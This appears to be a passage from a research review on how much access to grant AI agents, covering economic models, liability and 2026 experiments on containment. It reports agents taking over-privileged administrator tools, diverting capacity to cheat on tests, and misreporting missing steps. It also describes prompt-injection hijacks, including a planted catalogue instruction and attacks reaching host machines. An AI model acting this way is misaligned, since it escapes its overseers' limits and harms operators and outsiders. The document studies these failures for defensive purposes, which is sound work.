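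Choi didn't estimate the equation from data, but illustrates it with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, setting the global average of $4.88 million equal to a severity of 1. Retail then has a severity of 0.71, financial services 1.25 and healthcare 2. In this illustration, retailers accept an upgrade from capability 0.5 to 2, while financial and healthcare firms reject it. But Choi acknowledges that the choice of scale is arbitrary. If the global average were set at 2, retail would have a severity of about 1.4 and could experience the paradox too. The figures can be used to rank industries by the cost of their breaches, but they can't show that any industry is deploying less because AI has improved.

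Choi proposes testing the paradox by comparing how deployment responds to better AI in industries with high and low breach costs, and among firms with strong and weak access controls. If deployment kept rising steadily at firms with high breach costs and weak controls, the paradox would not describe them.

Finally, the damage in Choi's model comes from breaches, and the attacker never adapts to what the firm does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that causes the loss itself. The owner decides how much capacity to delegate but can't control how the agent uses it. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score, such as passing a software test in a way that causes losses later. It diverts capacity until the business income it gives up outweighs the gain in its score. Spending more on defence against outsiders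 would do little to reduce this kind of loss, but delegating less capacity would at least limit it.

### When to take control back

The firm in Choi's model sets its level of deployment once, but the right amount of access can change during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be reversible and should not simply grow as the agent matures. Even if the agent stays the same, a security control may fail or the agent may enter conditions in which nobody has evaluated it.

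An agent's recent mistakes may be another reason to withdraw control. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies what a supervisor should do if failures cluster. It describes a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. A mistake like this can remain in the agent's context and mislead it again.

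They represent clustering with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In their simulation, the rate works as follows:

Failure rate now = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × fading effects of past failures

Checking effort runs from 0 to 1. At full effort, a human supervisor stops earlier failures from causing new ones, but baseline failures continue. When the agent works alone, only a small automatic safeguard checks it.

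In a model by Yan and colleagues, a supervisor can direct the work with the agent's help or let the agent run by itself. Human control has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time and agent control 1.5, and each handover costs extra. The supervisor chooses how hard to check and how urgently to switch between the two arrangements. The score rises with progress and final quality, and falls with costs and instability. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a policy that makes these choices from the record of past failures.

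The trained policy takes over more urgently after a run of failures. When things have been quiet under human control, it checks less and becomes readier to hand the work back. Starting with the agent in charge, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. Starting with a human, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. (The scores are negative because costs and penalties outweigh rewards, so values closer to zero are better.)

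Recording when failures happened made an important difference to the policy's score. A version that tracked only the number of failures scored −97.2 from a human start, worse than never delegating. The comparison uses one training run per version, and the published uncertainty ranges don't include variation between runs.

The amount of human control depended heavily on the assumed strength of clustering. When the agent started in charge, humans controlled the work for 0.9% of the time with clustering at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much, and raising it from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover fees made the policy keep its starting arrangement for longer, so a company's initial choice matters more if it makes takeovers cumbersome.

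Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster. Yan and colleagues examined recorded coding sessions from five software projects and tested their predictions on 78 sessions containing 52 failures. They also used 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. In both datasets, a model given data on earlier failures predicted later ones better than a matched model without that data. They call the analysis exploratory because the failure labels are provisional and they settled on the larger test set after trying earlier versions of the model.

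Better prediction doesn't prove that one failure causes the next. An unusually difficult task could produce a cluster of unrelated mistakes, in which case checking the agent's earlier work would prevent fewer new mistakes than it does in the simulation. Yan and colleagues did not estimate the effect of checking from either dataset. They assume that checking weakens clustering, and support this assumption with experiments in which outside feedback helped models repair code.

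The policy is also poorly suited to sudden disasters. It sets the rate at which a takeover happens, so the exact moment is random. The highest rate allowed is 4 per unit of time in a task lasting 8 units. If those units were hours, the average wait for a takeover at that rate would still be 15 minutes, and an agent can delete a database much faster. The model assumes the supervisor sees each failure immediately, so any delay in detection would add to the wait. Yan and colleagues accept that critical incidents may need an immediate override and treat permissions and separated environments as the first line of defence. Their model holds the distribution of damage from each failure fixed, so it can suggest when an agent should get control back but not how much access should come with it.

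## Economic models of who bears the loss

In Choi's basic model, the firm pays for every breach, so it has a reason to limit access. In practice, the person who grants an agent access is often not the one who pays when it fails.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from weak technology. Systems fail when the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. He gave the example of cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had less fraud, although they spent less on security. The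 countries' banking systems differed in other ways that may have mattered, but a lack of spending can't explain the higher fraud in the three European countries.

Anderson's paper helped found the field of security economics. It drew on three older ideas from economics that also apply to agents: externality, moral hazard and the market for lemons.

### Three ways the cost lands on someone else

An externality is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Anderson observed that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack a large company. Similarly, if a hijacked coding assistant adds malicious code to an open-source library, the harm falls on strangers who install the library and had no say in which token the developer gave the assistant.

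Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. A developer who gives an agent a broad access token avoids having to change its permissions repeatedly, while the employer bears most of the loss if data leaks. The employer may in turn take more risk with its customers' data than with its own. An agent vendor has a reason to set permissive defaults because it loses users if its product interrupts them too often, and if such a default leads to a deleted database, the data lost is the customer's.

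The platform that issues credentials also has an incentive to let them grant broad access. Anderson argued that a company trying to dominate a software market has to attract the developers who build on its platform, and that strict security makes their work harder. A platform that withdrew tokens with broad access would break existing tools and annoy those developers. If it keeps these tokens and one is stolen, the token's owner suffers most of the damage.

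When sellers know more about quality than buyers do, bad products can drive good ones out of the market. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 as a market for "lemons", a slang term for bad used cars. An employer buying an agent may be unable to tell how well it contains failures. Suppose half the agents on sale have strong containment and are worth $100 a month to the employer, and half have weak containment and are worth $40. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If agents with strong containment cost $80 a month to supply, vendors lose money on them and stop offering them. Only the weak agents remain, even though both sides would gain from the sale of a strong one at $90. A trusted independent test of containment would solve this problem.

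### When an agent's actions harm outsiders

Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "externality of action" for the harm an agent does to outsiders through its actions. In their example, a manufacturer lets a procurement agent order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

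If every order is at the limit, the manufacturer overpays by about 333,000 rupees. The rival loses sales, and workers may be at risk if the supplies affect safety. The manufacturer could have prevented most of this harm with a lower limit or a weekly review, but it would have paid their full cost while the rival and the workers received part of the benefit.

The usual remedy is to make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that several things contributed here: the vendor's page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders, and the long gap between reviews. Nobody can divide the cost fairly without a record of what the agent read and did. The agent also does more harm than a clerk who misread the page, because the clerk would make one bad order while the agent keeps ordering until someone corrects the page or stops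 it.

### A firm that pays a quarter of the loss

Choi's model can show how much more access a firm grants when others share its losses. The earlier invented firm with weak containment and the new AI has a loss severity of 4, a capability of 4 and a readiness of 5. If the firm pays only a quarter of the damage from a breach, it decides as though severity were 1, and its best deployment is 4 + 5 + 1 − 2√(1 × 4) = 6.

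| | Firm bears all losses | Firm bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 6 |
| Security spending | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of a breach | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total expected loss | 8 | 48 |
| Part borne by others | 0 | 36 |
| Firm's own profit | 2 | 18 |
| Social result | 2 | −18 |

The social result is the firm's profit minus the losses that others bear. The firm that bears a quarter of the loss deploys three times as much AI as the other firm and makes nine times the profit, but others lose twice the amount of that profit. The two firms spend the same amount on security, so an auditor who compared only their security budgets would see no difference.

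A firm that underestimated its losses would make the same choices, as the earlier example of misjudged severity showed, but it would lose money and might correct its mistake. The firm here has judged its own costs correctly and will find that its choice is profitable.

Better AI makes the conflict worse. With the old AI, which has a capability of 1, the firm that bears a quarter of the loss deploys 5 and earns 12.5, and the social result is −2.5. After the upgrade, its profit rises to 18 and the social result falls to −18. If the firm bore all its losses, the same upgrade would lead it to cut deployment from 3 to 2, but it has no reason to do so when it passes most of them on. Choi similarly finds that harm to outsiders widens the range of conditions in which society would want less deployment as AI improves.

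In this example, the firm must bear more than 64% of the loss before its deployment does more good than harm. The threshold depends on the invented numbers. The calculation also leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as lower prices for the firm's customers, which would improve the social result.

### Unverified work as an unpriced risk

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly let agents do work that nobody checks. Computing power makes agents' work cheaper every year, but checking it takes experienced people's time. In their model, checking a task costs more when wages are higher or mistakes take longer to show, and less when the checker has more experience.

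A firm checks an agent's work only if checking costs less than the expected loss it would save the firm itself. In a hypothetical case, checking an agent's software change costs $50 and catches any fault. An unchecked change has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage, of which the firm would bear $2,000. Checking would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $20, so the firm doesn't check, even though the $50 check would prevent $200 of expected loss across everyone affected.

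Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality and measure it as:

Harmful unverified work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of agent work

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. If a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day with an alignment of 0.95, and its staff check 600 of them, the formula gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 20 harmful tasks. If the agents do 2,000 tasks and the staff still check 600, the result is 70. The harm more than triples when the work doubles because the number of human checks stays the same.

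This harm is difficult to price because it looks like successful work. One example from Catalini and colleagues is a codebase that passes all its functional tests but contains a hidden vulnerability. The firm benefits immediately, but the damage may appear years later in someone else's systems. Using another AI to check the work lowers the cost, but they warn that similar models miss similar errors, so the checker may accept the first model's mistakes.

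Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for the damage their agents cause. If the firm in the software example had to pay for all the damage, checking would save it $200 instead of $20, and it would choose to check. They suggest that governments could require firms to hold insurance or set aside capital once their agents passed a certain level of autonomy, with the amount depending on the scale of deployment and the potential harm. To price the risk, insurers would first need standard incident reports and reliable records of what agents did. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of systems close to AGI.

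Liability can't make a firm verify work that nobody can verify at any price, but it can give the firm a reason to use fewer agents or limit their access. The formula doesn't capture the effect of limiting access, because it counts a task done with a read-only token the same as one done with an administrator's password. The argument also depends on assumptions about costs, and the core model takes the verification budget as given. If better monitoring made verification much cheaper, firms would do more of it even without new liability.

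### When prices restrain an agent, and when they fail

Market prices may also affect what an agent does with the resources it controls. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models the agent described earlier, which diverts computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task such as cheating on a software test. The agent tries to maximise:

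Expected share of profit kept × profit from useful work + reward from the unauthorised task

Falling wages can limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return some capacity to useful work. Total output and profit are still lower than they would be without the diversion.

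This restraint works only on an agent that values profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because revenue pays for its computing. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that an agent has no interests of its own, and that it goes wrong because its instructions are incomplete, it reads things its owner never sees, and its owner sees the results but not the actions behind them. The procurement agent fits this account better, since it followed a planted instruction and a change in wages would not have stopped it.

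Prices can also fail when diversion creates a risk for everyone. Pinter assumes that more diversion raises the chance of a common loss, a single event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter motivates this assumption with the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A common loss reduces profit but not the agent's test score. As the risk grows, the agent can expect less from useful work, so it diverts more, which raises the risk further.

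For some parameter values, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one illustration, a common loss destroys 99% of output. Agents might divert about 3% of capacity, which makes the chance of a common loss roughly 14%, or they might divert about 87% of capacity, which makes a loss almost certain. There is also an unstable equilibrium at about 35% diversion. The outcome depends on what agents expect other agents to do. If the chance of a common loss doesn't depend on diversion, there is only one possible outcome.

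The common loss is an externality because each firm is too small to change the risk noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. In another example, firms install 1 unit of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. This doesn't always justify a tax on AI capacity, because in Pinter's two-sector version, more capacity in one sector can draw agents in the other back to useful work. A small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

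More checking also has a mixed effect on welfare. If all firms check their agents more closely, the agents do more useful work, which pushes wages up and weakens the restraint from prices. But Pinter finds that people would gain if firms together moved a little money from buying AI capacity to checking it, because that would reduce diversion and the common risk.

The paper has no data on how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter instead asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for three assessments each of an imaginary British economy in which 10,000 identical software firms each use the same coding agent for 1,000 hours a year. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would survive that loss.

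The central answers ranged from 1% to 6.5% for diversion, 0.5% to 2.5% for the chance of a loss, and 80% to 90% for surviving income. From these, Pinter calculated that agents would divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. The common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and every set of central answers produced a single outcome.

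These results are weak evidence about real firms. The low diversion comes mainly from the language models' estimates, so the calculation can't confirm it. The models also used different definitions of diversion. Some included only cheating on tests within a firm, while others included interference with shared systems. Their estimates were much worse in unfavourable scenarios, and two of the 36 scenarios they supplied implied chances of about 68% and 83% that a common loss would occur.

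### Do operators already pay enough?

Operators arguably already have plenty of reason to be careful. A company whose agent deletes its database loses its own data and working time. Customers may leave after a leak, and business customers can require compensation in their contracts. The firm in the example above spends 6 on security even though it bears only a quarter of the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to help too, because once agents make most output cheap, firms that can verify and guarantee their results should be able to charge more.

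These pressures work best when the operator or its customer suffers the loss and can tell what caused it. A company that could lose the only copy of its own records already has enough incentive to protect them. Reputation is less effective when damage appears years later or passes through several companies, because customers don't know whom to avoid. A contract protects the people who signed it, but the users of a poisoned open-source library have usually signed nothing with the company whose agent poisoned it. A small operator may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes, even if its contracts require it to.

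Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that severe penalties combined with unclear rules can make firms too cautious, so that they avoid things a regulator would have allowed. They cite Frey and Presidente (2024), who found that the European Union's data protection law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that it hurt smaller firms most. The study did not measure the law's privacy benefits, so it can't show whether they justified the lost profits.

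The same applies to approval prompts, because a person's time may be worth more than the harm that a review prevents. Darapaneni and colleagues compare the two costs in a formula:

Cost per action = review cost × share reviewed + harm × share unreviewed × (1 + β × share unreviewed)

Harm is the expected damage from one unreviewed action, and β describes how quickly mistakes spread when other actions also go unreviewed. When β is 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed if harm is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% if harm is 80% of the review cost.

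But how many actions a firm reviews depends on whose harm it counts. If the harm is 80% of the cost of a review and the firm bears three-eighths of that harm, or 30% of the review cost, it leaves 78% of actions unreviewed instead of 8%. This saves the firm money but raises the total cost per action from 0.99 to 1.57 times the cost of a review. Darapaneni and colleagues note that nobody has measured the harm from unreviewed actions or how quickly it spreads, so a company can't yet use the formula to decide how many approvals to require.

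## Experiments on agents with wider and narrower access

The models in the previous sections use invented figures for how far a failure spreads, how much of its access an agent uses, and how much work containment prevents. In 2026, several research teams began to measure these quantities by testing agents and access controls on simulated work.

### How far a hijacked agent can reach

A data agent answers questions about a company's records by writing database queries and running code. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source data agents: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. DeepAnalyze used its own small language model, and the other three used DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers ran 350 attacks on each agent, either planting hostile content in its data or sending it hostile requests as a user. In 150 of these, they tried to hijack the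 agent, which means making it take unauthorised actions or reveal protected data.

They graded each attempted hijack by its furthest effect. Blocked attacks had no effect. The mildest successful attacks affected a single response, and others changed how the agent behaved for the rest of the session. More serious attacks reached the agent's container or sandbox. The worst reached the host, meaning the underlying machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace.

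| Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 76.0% | 59.3% | 63.3–76.7% |
| One response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3–12.7% |
| Rest of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3–19.3% |
| Container or sandbox | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Host | 9.3% | 0% | 2.7–4.7% |

DB-GPT runs the code its model writes inside a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Attackers hijacked DB-GPT more often than any other system, in 61 of 150 cases, but 17 of those attacks stopped at the container and none reached the host. They hijacked DataInterpreter in only 36 cases, but 14 of those attacks reached the host, where an attack can install a scheduled task that keeps repeating the attacker's actions. A buyer who compared only success rates would therefore rank DB-GPT last, although it was the only system that avoided the worst outcome, an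 attack reaching the host.

This comparison covered four different products, and nobody tested DB-GPT with its sandbox switched off. DataInterpreter also often failed to connect to the database, so many attacks on it had no database to act on. But the sandbox plausibly explains the missing host-level cases, because it blocks the agent's code from reaching the machine.

Wang and colleagues also replaced DB-GPT's language model and kept everything else the same. Their results add up to 32 successful hijacks in 150 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32 with GPT-5.2 and 34 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 61 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the model thus roughly halved the chance of a hijack, while the sandbox limited how far a hijack could spread. The researchers didn't publish severity grades for the replacement models.

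A sandbox can't protect the database, because the agent needs access to it to do its job. Attackers who combined the answers to several permitted queries reconstructed protected records from DB-GPT in 44% of attempts. Many data agents also connect through one shared account that can read far more than the user is allowed to see. Protecting the records would require narrower database permissions and a limit on what the agent reveals over a whole session.

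Limits on time and spending matter too. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a database query once it had started. In successful attacks that triggered resource-intensive queries, its work took an average of 46 times as long as normal, and eight runs exceeded the researchers' 30-minute limit.

Wang and colleagues found that Databricks Genie Code, a commercial data agent, was better protected against hijacking, with only one of 150 attempts succeeding. The agent often cited the policy that prevented it from complying. But planted documents that contradicted other evidence still misled it in 40 of 50 cases. A user may therefore act on a wrong answer even when the agent can't take unauthorised actions itself.

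### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

Agents may use more authority than a task requires even when nobody attacks them. Suppose a company asks an agent to change an employee's reporting manager. The agent could use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses both steps. Either would complete the task, but a mistake made directly in the database could do more damage and go unnoticed for longer.

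This is one of 544 scenarios in ToolPrivBench, a set of tests for whether agents choose more privilege than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see how agents respond to setbacks. An agent has five turns, and it counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

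Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rates include both an agent's first choice of tool and its choices after an error, and for some models the choices after errors contribute much more. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 53 scenarios. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only five of them. In 13 it tried one ordinary tool first, and in 35 it tried two. A company that tested this model only with tools that worked would miss most of these cases.

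Most models also took administrator powers or bypassed a safety check more often than they acted on more people or records than necessary. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, used more privilege than it needed in 74.1% of the scenarios where the powerful tools bypassed a check, but in 28.3% of those where the tools affected a wider range of targets. This suggests that operators should be especially careful about leaving an administrator's tool available as a fallback.

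Training agents to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop them from making over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. A Qwen model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Neither result is very surprising, since changing an employee's manager is a legitimate request and the agent has permission to use every tool on offer.

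Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, while its general knowledge and mathematics scores fell by at most one percentage point.

In every scenario, an ordinary tool can do the job, since otherwise using the powerful one couldn't be called excessive. In a real company, an agent often can't know whether an error is temporary. If the ordinary tool is broken, an agent that refuses to use anything stronger will leave the work undone. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often agents misuse their access at work.

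### Showing the agent each tool's privilege

Elastic least privilege puts a price on access, but its designers left open whether agents would respond to prices. Three of them and a new colleague took up that question in October 2026 in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues). They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In one version, they added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In another, they left the descriptions alone and instructed the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before moving to a stronger one. They also tested a version with both changes and one with neither.

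The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the large model that most often used powerful tools too early, illustrate the differences:

| Share of scenarios | Neither | Privilege shown | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool too early | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Completed the task | 96.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
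| Completed it without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |

Showing the agent each tool's privilege halved the rate of early use of powerful tools but had little effect on whether the agent eventually used one. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. With no guidance, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. When it could see each tool's privilege, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Every ordinary tool in the test works on the second attempt, so the agent never needed the powerful tool.

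The plain instruction worked at least as well as the notes on most models. It reduced early use much more than the notes did on all three Qwen models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, the two reduced early use about equally, but the instruction led to more tasks completed without a powerful tool. For GPT-5.2, the share was 68.9% with the instruction and 52.4% with the notes. Part of the reason may be that the instruction told agents what to do after an error, while the notes only described the tools.

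For seven of the eight models, combining the two raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool. It sometimes lowered overall task completion slightly, by about five percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone worked better than the combination.

To test whether the content of the notes mattered, Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes about response times in the same format. These didn't reduce early use on any model, and they raised it by 12.1 percentage points on DeepSeek-V3.2. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, the original notes kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were replaced by random numbers. The labels therefore needn't be perfect, but an agent may also follow a wrong one. An attacker who could edit tool descriptions could list a low cost for a dangerous tool to make agents more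 likely to use it.

Without any guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used powerful tools too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure under the benchmark, although many operators would want an agent to stop and report errors before using an administrator's tool.

The researchers ran each condition only once, and some of their baseline rates differ greatly from those in the original study. Llama-3.1-8B was over-privileged in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% when Yang and colleagues tested it. In the new test it often called tools that didn't exist, which ended the run before it could choose a powerful one. Agents in the experiment could ignore the labels, and the researchers recommend using them alongside enforced limits. They haven't yet tested labels together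 with an enforced budget, as elastic least privilege would require.

### Permissions chosen for each task

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so an operator could instead remove unnecessary permissions before work begins. But it is hard to predict which ones the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures how well software can do this for an imaginary company with six departments and 15 permissions. The researcher gave each permission a weight of 1 to 3 based on its risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points.

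Limiting agents to the permissions of their department removed 27.9% of this exposure. The researcher then trained a small language model on 500 example tasks to predict which permissions each task requires. On 100 new tasks, the department limits and the predictions together removed 84.4% of the exposure, leaving fewer than 5 of the 31 points. But in 23 of those tasks they also removed at least one necessary permission, so the agent would have to request more access or leave the work unfinished.

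The 84.4% figure measures how much access the software removed, including permissions it wrongly removed. It doesn't measure how much misuse the software blocked, because all the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out or came under attack. An attacker who could influence a task's description might also get the software to grant too much access.

The researcher could make the software more or less generous by changing how confident it had to be before granting a permission. At the strictest setting, it granted everything needed in 73% of tasks, and the unnecessary permissions had an average weight of 0.42 points per task. At the most generous setting, it granted everything needed in 84% of tasks, with an average excess of 0.97 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, granted everything needed in 89% of tasks, with an average excess of 1.12 points. Reaching 90% required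 a setting with an excess of 2.88 points, more than double the excess at 89%.

Before the experiment, the researcher decided that the system would be ready for use if it denied necessary access in fewer than 10% of tasks and at least 90% of the permissions it granted were correct, averaged across permission types. No setting met both conditions. The researcher blames this partly on permissions that are too broad. For example, permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential records, and no prediction can separate them.

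Rules against dangerous combinations can block many more legitimate tasks if they apply to everything a department might do. The researcher tested a case where an attacker bypasses the predictions and only the department limits and combination rules remain. In the data and analytics department, the rules reduced exposure by 13.6% but blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks. Across all departments they blocked 57 tasks, 56 of which would never have used the forbidden combination. Checking combinations as the agent uses them, as Muruaga's gateway does, should avoid most of these mistakes, but the researcher didn't test this.

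### How often a person must step in

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts how often this happens. The paper's agent design, PRUDENTIA, labels everything an agent reads as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If that model does read untrusted text, it then needs approval for consequential actions, such as sending money, except when it sends information to people already entitled to read it.

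Earlier designs enforced similar rules, but the planning model wasn't given them and often broke them unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA gives the model the rules so that it can avoid this when planning. PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten.

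The researchers tested PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks. Over five runs with OpenAI's o4-mini model, it completed an average of 73.2% of tasks and needed a person 19.2 times per run. FIDES, an earlier design with the same security rules, completed 75.7% but needed a person 36.8 times. PRUDENTIA nearly halved the interruptions, but its completion rate was 2.5 percentage points lower. The count includes only interruptions during tasks that the agent completed, but the small difference in completion can't explain most of the reduction.

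With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Better containment can therefore save people time when the alternative is an agent that constantly asks for approval, rather than one that never asks.

In some tasks, the protection had no measurable drawback. On WASP, a set of tests in which agents use simulated websites, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack, never needed a person and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the tasks were simple ones, posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written. An agent asked to act on the contents of an email has to read text that may contain an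 attack.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without real people, assuming that a person would approve the actions needed for a legitimate task and stop any that came from an attack. This assumption matters especially for endorsements. If someone endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the agent can act on that instruction several times without asking again. Approving each action separately would take longer but give the person more chances to notice the instruction.

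### Reviewing changes before they become permanent

A coding agent may change hundreds of files, and a person who approves each command often can't tell what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of file misuse by agents. They then built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent work first and then has the user review the results.

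YoloFS stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files untouched, but the agent sees the files as if they had been changed. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either accepts the changes or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also records the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

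This works for changes but can't undo the reading of a secret. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file that no rule covers. Suppose an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package tries to read the user's login key and alter a settings file. YoloFS blocks the read until the user decides, and holds the altered settings file for review. The user can make the decision about the key permanent, so they don't have to write a complete set of rules in advance.

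Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden, destructive side effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of its task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

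Eleven tasks are too few to establish how often agents would correct themselves. Even if they were a random sample of such accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The original files remain until the user accepts the changes, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on self-correction. But if the agent doesn't correct a bad change, the user has to notice it in the final review, which may be difficult after a long session. The protection also covers only files. An agent with a password for an online database could still delete records there, and discarding its file changes wouldn't restore them.

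### Is the trade-off steep or mild?

These experiments mostly suggest that a company can prevent most of the potential damage from agents while losing little work, if containment limits the effects of the agents' actions. YoloFS had no measurable effect on success in routine tasks, and PRUDENTIA completed only slightly less work with far fewer interruptions. A company loses more work for each reduction in damage when software has to predict what an agent will need. The most thorough permission scoping, for example, denied necessary access in nearly a quarter of tasks.

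These experiments use constructed scenarios, and some of the design choices make containment appear to reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly. ToolPrivBench guarantees that a less powerful tool will work, and the tasks in WASP don't require the agent to read untrusted text. Real work includes tasks that need broad access, so containment could reduce usefulness more in practice.

The experiments also measure success rates and levels of severity, which can't be added up like money. Suppose each hijack in the data agent tests cost $1,000 if it stopped short of the host. DB-GPT's 61 hijacks, none of which reached the host, would cost $61,000. If a hijack that reached the host cost $2,000, DataInterpreter's 36 hijacks, including 14 that reached it, would cost $50,000, less than DB-GPT's. If reaching the host cost $100,000, DataInterpreter's total would be about $1.4 million. None of these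 experiments measured one agent's financial losses at several levels of access, so they can't show how steeply losses rise as access grows.

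## Studies and surveys of the people who grant access

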